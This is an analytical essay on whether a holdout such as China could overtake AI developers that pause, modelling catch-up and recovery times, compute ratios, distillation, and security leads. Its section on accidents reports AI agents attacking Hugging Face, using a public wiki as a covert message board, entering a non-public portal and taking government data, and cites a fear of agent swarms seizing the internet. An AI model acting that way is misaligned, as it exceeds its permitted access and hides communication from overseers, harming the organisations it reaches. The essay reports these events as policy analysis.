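Gan's full model also estimates the effects of larger changes. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the holdout's research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. These gains are modest for such drastic measures, and the model leaves out what the measures would cost and whether they are feasible. Gan's standard follower depends unusually heavily on diffusion, so halving the rate of diffusion would probably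 delay a holdout with more chips by less.

tilmanr and Schaeffer would concentrate on distillation, because they think it has a large influence on Chinese models and is comparatively easy to fix. The formula can give a rough idea of how much time that would buy. Take the nine-to-one case, in which the holdout's own research supplies 0.33 of its pace. Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves several-fold in compute. If that means threefold, distillation raises the holdout's pace to 0.58, and other kinds of copying supply the remaining 0.42. Blocking all distillation on the first day of the pause would then lengthen the catch-up time from 9.9 months to about 11.6.

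Less than two months is a short time, and it is probably an overestimate. The calculation applies the saving to all of the holdout's research, whereas distillation mainly makes it cheaper to train a finished model. It also assumes that the block works perfectly, but millions of customers would still be using the participants' models, and a few billion tokens would be hard to notice among all that use. Taking the best models off the market would be more effective, but the participants would lose the revenue that lets them keep their chips and staff.

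The other kinds of copying are harder to stop. AI Futures Project points out that people learn a good deal about a model by talking to it, reading its documentation or hiring someone who worked on it. Very strict secrecy, such as moving researchers to a military base and taking away their phones, would make many of them quit. This would be a particular problem for a paused company, which needs to keep its team together for the restart and already has less exciting work to offer.

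People who oppose a pause can't easily argue both that China can't innovate and that a short American pause would hand it the lead for good. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, observes that the need for global coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake, and notes a tension between this and other arguments about Chinese progress, sometimes made by the same people. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying, they will slow down a great deal as they approach a leader that has stopped. They could race straight past only if much of their progress were their own, in which case a crackdown on distillation would do little to hold them back.

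A leader that slows down is in a much better position than one that stops. tilmanr and Schaeffer ask how large the gap would be in that case, which can be calculated with Gan's model. Suppose the leader starts six units ahead and continues at half its old speed. If the holdout's own research runs at a third of the leader's old speed, as in the nine-to-one case, the gap shrinks to about 1.8 units after two years and approaches 1.5 units without ever closing.

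In the 3.5-to-one case, the holdout's own pace is 0.53, slightly faster than the slowed leader, so it overtakes after almost three years. A small difference in the holdout's own pace therefore determines whether a leader at half speed keeps its lead, but it changes the catch-up time after a full halt by only about two months.

### What the published estimates measure

Most published figures for the American lead don't measure how long a holdout would need to match developers who have stopped. They differ in whether they assume the leader keeps advancing, whose chips they count, and whether they compare public models or each side's best models. The table lists the figures cited most often.

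| Estimate | What it is | Is the leader moving? | Whose compute? | Released or internal models? | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 4 months | Average measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026 | Yes | None counted | Released | Reading a lag as a catch-up time |
| AI Futures Project: 3 to 6 months | China's lag in a scenario, through 2028 | Yes | One pooled Chinese project and the leading American one | Mostly internal | Reading a scenario as a measurement |
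| AI Futures Project, as used by Gan: lag of 4 to 8 months, catch-up time of about 12 | Two judgements | Yes for the lag, no for the catch-up time | No explicit count | No distinction | Reading an input as a result |
| Anthropic: 12 to 24 months | Possible lead by 2028 if the United States tightens its policies | Yes | National totals | Not specified | Reading a goal as today's lead |
| Freedom Frequency: 6 to 9 months | Current lead of American labs | Yes | National totals, about 7 to 1 | Not specified | Combining a gap between labs with a ratio between countries |

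Epoch AI's four-month lag is the best-supported number here, but it was measured while both sides were developing models. With compute ratios between 3.5 to one and nine to one, a follower four months behind would need about five and a half to six and a half months to match a leader that had stopped. A government that mistook the lag for the catch-up time would expect to lose its lead about one and a half to two and a half months too early. The longer average lag of seven months, for Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025, would give a catch-up time of about nine to 12 months at the same ratios.

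The three-to-six-month lag comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The group estimated that the United States had five times as many advanced chips as China, then assumed that China would concentrate its chips while American companies kept theirs apart. Without that assumption, the same reasoning leads to a longer lag. The figure therefore describes a different situation from that of today's Chinese companies, which still compete with one another for chips.

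Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is the easiest to misuse. It is the lead Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure if they tightened export controls and stopped distillation. Its May 2026 paper described the current American lead as "at least several months". A writer who mistakes 24 months for the current lead could conclude that the United States could pause for two years without falling behind. Even if the policies worked, the figure would describe a lead over a follower with less access to chips and American models than it has now, so it can't be combined with today's ratios to work out a catch-up time.

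Dan Wang's figures in Freedom Frequency are close to other recent estimates, and each is reasonable by itself, but combining them causes problems. With a nine-month lag and a compute ratio of seven to one, the formula gives a catch-up time of about 14 months. If the leading American lab has only 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese rival, the catch-up time is 12 months, and if the lag is also six months instead of nine, it falls to eight. A range of eight to 14 months is too wide to be of much use.

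Estimates for one kind of capability are also easily mistaken for estimates of overall catch-up time. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. None of Moonshot's published results for K3 tested cybersecurity, so they don't show that his estimate was wrong. A holdout could match the frozen frontier in writing software months before it matched it in attacking computer networks, or the other way round, so forecasts should give a separate catch-up date for each ability.

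Whether the comparison uses released or internal models may matter more than any of this. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from 2026, compares Kimi K2.6, released in April, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Their overall Artificial Analysis scores were nearly the same, 54 and 53, which suggests a lag of about two months. But Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, and the post estimates a lag of about six months if that model is the target.

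At compute ratios between 3.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, a holdout two months behind would catch up in about three months, and one six months behind would take eight to ten. Public rankings could therefore show a tie in the spring even though the holdout would not match the participants' best model until autumn.

The frozen frontier in the worked case includes unreleased models, so the six-month lag has to be measured against those. If it was instead measured between released models, and the participants' internal models were two months ahead of their released ones, the holdout would start eight months behind and reach the frozen frontier after about 11 to 13 months.

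## If the holdout draws level, who leads after training resumes?

When the holdout matches the frozen frontier, the two sides have equally good models. The holdout then has nobody left to copy and must rely on its own research, while the participants can return to their old pace once the pause ends. Before the pause, at a compute ratio of nine to one, the holdout was gaining as much each month as the participants. It draws level after about ten months, but by then its pace has fallen to a third of what it was.

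If the holdout's models draw level, the side with more compute could still pull ahead once training resumes. A ranking of models would not show the difference in compute. RAND compares China's position to that of a manufacturer whose competitor owns ten factories. The smaller firm can still make a competitive product, but the larger one has lower unit costs and can try more new products.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A holdout that has drawn level with a paused leader can no longer make progress this way, although its smuggled chips still work.

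### How long it takes to regain the lead

As before, let one unit of capability be the progress that the participants used to make in a month. The holdout's own pace is a, the pause lasts P months, and the holdout catches up after T months. The participants need another L months after the pause to restart their research. The holdout keeps advancing from month T until month P + L, so when the participants restart it is ahead by

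a × (P + L − T).

From then on the participants gain one unit a month and the holdout gains a, so the gap shrinks by 1 − a each month. The participants therefore regain the lead

a × (P + L − T) / (1 − a)

months after restarting. The table applies this to a 24-month pause with no restart delay and a holdout that began six months behind.

| Compute ratio | Holdout's own pace | Month it draws level | Its lead at month 24, in units | Months after restart until participants lead again | Total months the holdout is ahead |
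|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 1 | 0.20 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 3 | 15 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.33 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 7 | 21 |
| 3.5 to 1 | 0.53 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 18 | 34 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 41 | 58 |
| 1 to 1 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 18.0 | Never | No end |

The compute ratio affects recovery time much more than catch-up time. Reducing the participants' compute advantage from 24:1 to 3.5:1 brings parity forward by only four months, but makes the recovery six times as long. A faster holdout builds a bigger lead during the pause and is harder to catch afterwards, and if it matches the participants' pace, they never overtake it.

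A restart delay postpones the participants' return to the lead by more than the length of the delay. In the nine-to-one case, a six-month delay lets the holdout's lead grow to 6.7 units, and the participants then need ten months of work to erase it. They lead again 16 months after the pause ends, nine months later than they would have without the delay.

The formula assumes constant speeds and smooth progress. In practice, the participants would regain the lead when they finished a better model, which could be months after their research had caught up. The formula also assumes that they learn nothing from the holdout while they are behind, which is probably too pessimistic. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Building a product on a model is very different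 from learning how to train a better one, but open weights make copying easier.

If the participants could copy the holdout as fast as it had once copied them, they would regain the lead after about five months instead of seven at a ratio of nine to one, and after 11 months instead of 18 at 3.5 to one. The holdout could prevent much of this gain if it stopped publishing its models. Copying also can't put the participants ahead if their own research is no faster than the holdout's, because copying helps less as the gap narrows.

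New chips would change both sides' speeds. In the earlier invented example, the participants start with 90 units of chips and the holdout with ten. The holdout adds five a year, so its pace rises by about 40 percent over the two years, and it is 6.4 units ahead at month 24. The participants would need about five months to regain the lead if they kept buying 90 units a year during the pause, eight months if they bought 30 a year, and 12 months if they bought none.

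### Gan's model and the finish line

In Gan's fuller model, speeds are no longer constant. Each side's compute doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up research. With the same chips, a lab works ten times as fast at the top of the model's scale, where AI surpasses human scientists, as at the bottom, where AI automates machine-learning engineering.

In one run, the leader halts for 36 months while the follower advances from the first day. The follower passes the leader's capability level after 12 months, but the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. By the restart, the leader's compute has doubled six times, to 64 times its original size. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, its research is eight times as fast as before at the same capability. It covers the remaining distance in 3.6 months, which would have taken 18 months at the start.

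The follower's stock of chips has grown by the same factor as the leader's, but at equal capability its research runs at 0.131 times the leader's pace. In Gan's equations, the follower is about a fifth of the way up the scale when the leader restarts, and the leader passes it less than two months later.

This result depends on the very weak follower in Gan's calibration, equivalent to a compute ratio of almost 60 to one. Gan calculates that the leader could keep this follower behind it indefinitely by devoting less than 1 percent of its compute to capability research. The same equations give quite different outcomes for stronger followers that also start six months behind.

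| Follower's pace at equal capability | Compute ratio | Month it would finish if the leader never restarted | First to finish after a 24-month halt | First to finish after a 36-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 58 to 1 | 48 | Leader | Leader |
| 0.20 | 24 to 1 | 41 | Leader | Leader |
| 0.33 | 9 to 1 | 34 | Leader | Follower |
| 0.53 | 3.5 to 1 | 27.5 | Follower | Follower |

The leader finishes at month 30.5 after a 24-month halt and at month 39.6 after a 36-month halt. At a ratio of nine to one, the follower finishes before the 36-month halt ends. After the 24-month halt, the leader finishes about three and a half months before the follower, but a six-month restart delay would put it about a month behind.

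In the simple formula, the leader regains its lead after 18 months at a ratio of 3.5 to one, because the formula has no end point and no acceleration. In Gan's model, the follower reaches the top of the scale three and a half months after a 24-month pause ends. Whether the participants can risk waiting for the leader to recover therefore depends partly on how close AI is to a milestone that would decide the contest.

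Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months hurts a leader that pauses, because each month it sits out is worth more progress than the last. If compute didn't grow, the leader would still finish first at nine to one, even after a 36-month pause. The model also starts when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. A pause at an earlier stage, when self-improvement is slower, would follow the simple formula more closely.

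### When self-improvement makes a lead permanent

Some opponents of a slowdown think a lost lead could never be recovered. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril. Brose contrasts AI with the nuclear arms race, in which the United States could always answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building more. With AI, he says, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up", because the better models will improve faster.

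If Brose is right, the formula's assumption of constant speeds fails, but better models are only one source of research speed. The participants would have worse models but more chips. They can recover as long as their extra chips speed up research more than the holdout's better models do. Once that stops being true, the gap widens every month.

In Gan's equations, the outcome depends on whether the participants' advantage in chips outweighs the holdout's advantage in models. In the nine-to-one case, the participants' chips make their research three times as fast as the holdout's at equal capability. After a 24-month pause, the holdout's better models speed up its research by a factor of about 1.6, so the participants are still nearly twice as fast and they recover. In the 3.5-to-one case, the participants' chips give them a factor of only 1.9, while the holdout's models give it a factor of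 about three. The holdout's research is therefore faster than the participants' on the day they restart, and Brose's claim holds.

The factor of ten behind these figures is an assumption. Stronger self-improvement would make a lead permanent sooner. One reason to expect weaker self-improvement is that some better training methods help only in very large training runs, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from them.

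Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If the benefit rose steadily between those sizes, a side with nine times the training compute would get about 1.3 times as much out of the method, which would help the participants a little after a restart. Davidson concludes that such methods probably don't hold back software self-improvement very much.

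### If the holdout gets more chips

The recovery also depends on the participants still having a large compute advantage when they restart. A holdout could reduce that advantage by pooling the chips it has, making more, or buying them from abroad.

Pooling chips is the fastest of these. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that "national compute totals are not what matter" if China can concentrate enough chips in one lab. It thinks China has enough chips to match a training cluster of about 100,000, such as xAI's in Memphis, and possibly clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. It also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, so pooling would help less as training runs grew.

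In the earlier example, the pooled Chinese project had five units of compute and the leading American lab had 3.5. By the square-root rule, the project would do research about 1.2 times as fast as that lab, so the lab could never overtake it alone. All American chips together would still outnumber the project's nine to one.

The participants have plenty of chips to pool. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. If the leading lab restarted with three times its old compute, its recovery in the 3.5-to-one case would take about seven months instead of 18. But someone would have to take those chips from their current users, and a government that didn't start arranging this until month 24 could lose much of the benefit to delay.

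Chinese factories look less likely to reverse the result within two years. An Asia Society essay argues that people who say export controls have backfired overstate how quickly and how well China is replacing restricted imports. AI Futures Project expects China to still need some smuggled chips and wafers to keep pace in 2027 and 2028.

A lapse in export controls would have a faster effect. Suppose the ratio is nine to one for the first year of the pause, and then new imports cut it to three to one for the second. The holdout's pace rises from 0.33 to 0.58, and its lead at month 24 is 7.6 units instead of 4.7. The participants then need 18 months to recover instead of seven, because the gap is larger and closes more slowly.

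Such a lapse could involve older chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a reported American plan to sell chips about 18 months behind the best available. Nvidia's H200 still has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. As with the B30A, a buyer could make up for lower quality by ordering more chips.

People disagree about whether tighter controls would work. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies catch up to the frontier because American policymakers left loopholes open. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), Chatham House expects controls alone will largely fail to slow China, partly because of smuggling. If Chatham House is right, participants should plan for the lower ratios in the table, where the recovery takes a year and a half or more.

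### If the participants restart slowly

The formula assumes that the participants resume at their pace before the pause, which it sets at 1. If they resume at a lower pace r, the gap closes at r − a instead of 1 − a. A 30 percent loss of research speed, with no new chips to offset it, lengthens the recovery from seven months to 13 if the compute lead is nine to one, and from 18 months to more than four years if it is 3.5 to one. If r is below a, the participants do not recover.

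Losing staff could affect both a and r. Freedom Frequency notes that American labs attract many researchers from China with higher salaries, better access to compute and talented colleagues. A paused lab could still pay well, but only a holdout could offer capability research on a large cluster. If some of the departing staff joined the holdout, a would rise while r fell, and at 3.5 to one the gap between them is small.

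The participants might also choose to restart slowly. A government that had just paused AI for safety reasons would probably not let companies return to full speed at once. One of the pacing rules that Lifland and colleagues propose would let companies use a model for AI research only some time after it finished training, perhaps nine months. This rule would restrict little on the first day after a two-year pause, because every existing model would be old enough, but it would keep companies from using their first new models to speed up the recovery.

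At half their old speed, participants with a nine-to-one compute advantage would need 28 months to regain the lead. With a 3.5-to-one advantage, they would never regain it, because they would be progressing slightly more slowly than the holdout.

Parrack suggests that the United States could extend its lead by using, for example, twice as much compute for research as China. That works for a country that is still ahead, but a country 4.7 units behind with twice the holdout's compute would move at only about 1.4 times the holdout's speed and would take almost three years to recover.

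### If the holdout prevents the restart

All these calculations assume that the participants can restart. The holdout might use its temporary lead to stop them, by attacking their data centres or threatening harm if they resumed. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. In the formula, an attack that destroyed chips would lower the participants' pace, and a successful threat would let the holdout make L as long as it liked.

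Gan recognises this limit. The month-39.6 result measures who reaches the last milestone first, so the follower's temporary lead doesn't count. Gan's analysis of agreements treats being overtaken as a loss in itself, because a country might use its lead before either side reaches that milestone.

The holdout would have a long time to use its lead. Even at 24 to one, where the participants need only three months to recover, the holdout has the better models for 15 months, and the participants are not training for most of that time. In the constant-speed cases where the participants can recover, the lead is largest on the day they restart and then shrinks, so a holdout that expected to lose it would have the most reason to act around the end of the pause.

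## Which kind of lead matters for national security?

In the worked case, the holdout would have better models than the participants for more than a year. The harm it could do in that time depends on what it tried. Hackers need a good model and a modest number of chips, but an army that wants autonomous drones also needs factories, supplies and trained crews. An accident in the holdout's laboratories could hurt both sides, whichever side was ahead.

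### What people mean by leading

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese ones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him arguing that if China took the lead, its developers would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even without an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Anthropic adds that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could take over much of that work.

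Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States shouldn't stop while China continues, but asks "Lead in what?" One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. When a lead is claimed, Bauschard would ask whether the AI works outside a benchmark, whether its owner can deploy it at scale, and whether the lead will survive the rival's next release.

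Other writers divide the contest differently. Astral Codex Ten separates compute, models and applications. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting on the best models and China as betting on wide use of cheaper ones. According to the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, Ryan Fedasiuk, who thought Kimi K3 had cut the model gap to a couple of weeks, focuses on how compute shapes the balance of power. Anthropic ranks model intelligence first, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster.

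Specifying the harm resolves some of this disagreement. A government that wants to watch and censor its own citizens needs adequate models and enough chips to run them. It doesn't need better models than the United States has, so an American model lead would do little to prevent repression inside China. Restricting China's chips might limit the scale of that repression.

### Attacks on computer networks

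To break into a network, an attacker has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it and get in before the owner installs a fix. A defender can use the same AI model to find the weakness first. In 2026, selected defenders got access to Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public got a model about as capable. Anthropic reported that the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

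Other software makers also sped up their patching. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in October, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws.

In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency thought standard precautions would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Attackers like these don't need the best model, so a national lead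 in models gives their victims little protection.

A better model matters more for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two AI models had solved its hardest hacking exercise, which contained no planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours.

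A better model would give the holdout more time to exploit software flaws. Suppose its model finds a flaw three months before the participants' models can. Once the participants find it, the software's maker needs a week to write a fix and customers take a month to install it, so the holdout has more than four months to use the flaw. With equally good models, both sides might find it on the same day, but the holdout would still have about five weeks.

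During a full pause, the three-month gap could become much longer, because the participants' models would have stopped improving. The participants might learn of the flaw only when somebody noticed an attack, or when the holdout released its model and they could use it themselves.

Even a patch released quickly doesn't protect people who don't install it. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

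The participants would have about eight to ten months to prepare before the holdout matched their frozen models. They could use that time, and many of their spare chips, to fix every flaw that those models can find. They would still be exposed to flaws that only a better model could find.

Parrack argues that the American compute lead would protect the country even if Chinese models were equally good. With about nine times as much deployed AI, the United States could put several AI defenders against every AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. Whether this is enough depends on how much harm one successful attack can do.

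Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and one defender stops half of them, so 500 succeed. If nine defenders check each attempt, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of stopping it, only about two succeed. That is a big improvement for a bank that loses a little money in each break-in. But there is still an 86 percent chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is too high for a power grid if one success can shut it down. Nine copies of the same model would also tend to miss the same attacks, so the real result would probably be worse.

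The defenders would also need access to the systems they protect. JPMorganChase points out that many organisations of varying skill run American power grids, banks and hospitals, with little central support. A government can't use spare chips in a distant data centre to protect a small water company unless the company lets the government's AI agents into its systems.

Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Martin reported that David Chismon of the NCSC expects it to favour attackers in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts this and notes that Mythos found many systems at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to be fairly secure already. The evidence from 2026 fits both views, because well-run organisations could find and fix flaws very quickly,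 while those that neglected basic security became easier targets.

### Use in armies and economies

A new model doesn't strengthen an army until people have tested it, connected it to other systems and learned to use it. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new ability in targeting or drone coordination "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that general-purpose technologies have spread much more slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it mainly affected communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons.

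Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, is closer to Anthropic on the need for speed. Dotterrer expects rivals to reproduce new AI methods within weeks or months, giving the advantage to whoever fields them first. The US Department of Defense has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release, but this is a target and not evidence of how fast its units actually move.

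How quickly a better AI model improves national security can depend on how it is used. An intelligence office that already has a good AI tool could switch to a better model in a few weeks. A new drone force needs aircraft, operators, spare parts and tactics, and a better model won't supply them. According to JPMorganChase, AI had not decisively changed the military balance between major powers by May 2026, but it was producing gradual gains in intelligence, logistics and decision-making.

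The lead in the field can be very different from the lead in models. If each side starts work on a model the day it gets it, then

lead in the field = lead in models + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

Suppose one country gets a model six months before its rival but takes 24 months to field it, while the rival takes 15. The rival would field it three months earlier, despite starting with a worse model.

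Slow fielding alone would not protect the participants. In the worked case, with a compute ratio of nine to one, the holdout is ahead in models for 21 months. If both sides took two years to field each improvement, the holdout's lead in the field would start two years later but still last 21 months. The participants would gain more by learning to field models faster during the pause. That might be easier than usual, since their armed forces could spend two years on the same models instead of adapting to a new one every few months.

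The argument over adoption matters for national security. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) finds that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of government policy and constraints on the industry. Dotterrer cites the view that China's system for moving civilian technology into the military is built for fast adoption. JPMorganChase considers China's gains among the hardest to reverse.

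Ding thinks China is weaker at adoption than this suggests. Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing, and Ding finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian uses. These are reasons to doubt that China would automatically win if the two countries had equal models. But cloud adoption is an imperfect guide to AI adoption, and a country that is slow to modernise its offices can still build drones quickly.

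Amodei's drone example illustrates Bauschard's objection about industry. Suppose one country builds 10,000 drones a month, and they hit their targets 60 percent of the time. Another builds 2,000 a month with better software, and they hit 90 percent of the time. The first country gets 6,000 hits a month and the second gets 1,800. Even with perfect software, the second would get only 2,000.

The objection is weaker for work that needs little equipment. Better software can translate intercepted messages or plan deliveries without a new factory, so the number of model copies a government can run may limit what it can do. A compute lead helps most with this kind of work. It helps much less on a drone or ship that has lost its connection to the data centre, because the model then has to run on the chips on board.

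American companies have sold much of the capacity behind Parrack's figure of nine times as many AI workers to customers, so the government would need a way to get it in a crisis. More copies also can't always replace a better model. Nine independent attempts raise a 2 percent chance of solving a problem to about 17 percent, but they don't help if the problem is beyond the model's ability.

The compute lead still looks more useful for economic strength than a few months' lead in models. Companies need enough computing power to use AI every day, and many tasks don't require the best model. Electricity also matters, and China has more than twice America's generating capacity and is adding capacity 15 times faster, according to the Modern War Institute. But China can't use all of that power for AI while it is short of chips.

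### Short leads and decisive technologies

A state can use a short lead in models to do damage that outlasts the lead. If it had the best hacking model for two months, it could copy a rival's secret files, or hide a way back into a power company's network and use it years later. Even if the rival released a better model in the third month, that would not undo the theft. The same two-month lead would matter much less in a war over territory, where weapons, transport and supplies limit both sides.

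Even a longer monopoly on a powerful weapon doesn't guarantee permanent control. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The American stockpile was small for much of that time, with about a dozen bombs in 1947.

AI might be different if it became able to invent new weapons or improve itself very quickly. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei compares such AI to a new country of ten million people who can all do Nobel-level work in any field. A country with such AI might, for instance, learn to track all of its rival's nuclear submarines or disable the rival's military communications. If the rival had no defence, the first country could use this advantage to stop it from catching up.

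Which lead matters most depends on how far the technology is beyond the frozen frontier. If it is several years away, compute and the capacity to resume matter more than today's models, because the participants have time to restart and overtake the holdout. If it is only a few months away, the holdout could reach it during the pause, before the participants put their extra chips to use.

Anthropic's statements support two different views of how long an AI lead lasts. A company witness, Chhabra (2025), told the US Senate that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The company also argues that a compute advantage grows into a lasting advantage in AI. Yet in its May paper, it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. The argument for never falling behind is strongest if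 there is such a line, or if self-improvement makes a lead permanent, as Chris Brose of Anduril says in a quote reported by Thiessen.

Bauschard argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances unimportant, the government that built it might not still control it. This weakens the claim that the first country to build such an AI would win outright, but it doesn't make a Chinese lead harmless, since an AI that escaped Chinese control could also threaten the United States.

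A large lead could also provoke the other side. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. This motive would be stronger if the lead looked more decisive.

Ding doubts that a decisive technology is close, and jokes that human-level AI has been two years away since at least 2017. Repeated failed forecasts are a fair reason to be cautious about dates. But Ding wrote in the weeks after Anthropic's May paper, and Amodei says AI progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. Past technologies didn't help build their successors in this way, so their slow spread is weaker evidence about the speed of AI research than about how long armies and companies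 will take to use the results.

### Stolen weights and methods

A model lead gives no protection against theft, and it makes the leader's weights more valuable to steal. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than nine days, giving security staff a better chance to notice.

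Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, argues that frontier developers aren't on course to secure their systems against a foreign state and would probably need government help. Some of this work has begun. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run partly to protect its weights and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

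After a theft, the participants' extra chips would still let them run many more copies of the model than the thief could. That is an advantage in the economy or in large-scale intelligence work, but a poor defence against a small hacking team, which might need only a few machines to run the stolen model.

Stolen research methods are more dangerous over the long run than stolen weights, because weights give the thief one finished model, while a good training method may help with the next several. A participant that loses the untested ideas it has stored for its restart also loses part of its resumption capacity.

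### Accidents in the holdout's programme

No lead can stop another country's AI from causing accidents. OpenAI was one of the world's leading developers when its agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Its agents also used a German software wiki as a message board, entered a non-public Australian health-statistics portal and took data from American government websites. Parrack reported that by late October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. A Chinese developer alone at the frontier could have similar accidents with more capable agents.

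Amodei fears that within six to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of infected computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This risk has not been measured, and his concern depends on alignment not improving. But it illustrates why a lead is the wrong protection, since infected computers in American hospitals would be just as useless if American models were six months ahead.

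Anthropic argues that a large American lead would still help indirectly, because companies in a close race may neglect safety and the United States may have more influence over Chinese practice if it is well ahead. Only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. Ding isn't convinced that a large lead makes AI safer, and adds that tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder. The incidents at OpenAI are a reason to doubt that publishing more test results would be enough.

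A pause also limits participants' ability to warn others of dangerous behaviour, which they might discover while training frontier models. Once the holdout's models surpass those the participants had when they paused, the holdout will be the first to meet any new problem. Participants could continue safety research on their existing models, but those models might not show the problem. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned in December that developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed its limits, Faisal reported.

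During an AI incident, communication and recovery matter more than which country leads. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). RAND expects the ability to withstand and recover from disruption to become more important as AI incidents spread through infrastructure and supply chains. Extra compute could help contain rogue agents, but it would be no use to a hospital with no backup for its computers.

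### The Chinese case against American pacing

Chinese critics accept many of these dangers but reject the American remedy. The subtitle of Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reads "No winner can escape AI risks". *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security listed six risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime.

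Critics object that American pacing proposals are designed to keep the United States ahead. In Qi's article, Li Yong, a Chinese trade researcher, calls the warnings about runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming advantage. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

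At a Hong Kong forum on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said "development is paramount". Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said evidence and markets, rather than a few company chiefs, should set the pace of development.

The critics are right that Amodei aims to preserve the American lead. In his September essay, he says pacing should not sacrifice that lead, and he asks for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Participants that kept buying chips during a pause would also likely extend their compute lead. A Chinese official could reasonably see such a pause as a way to preserve American power.

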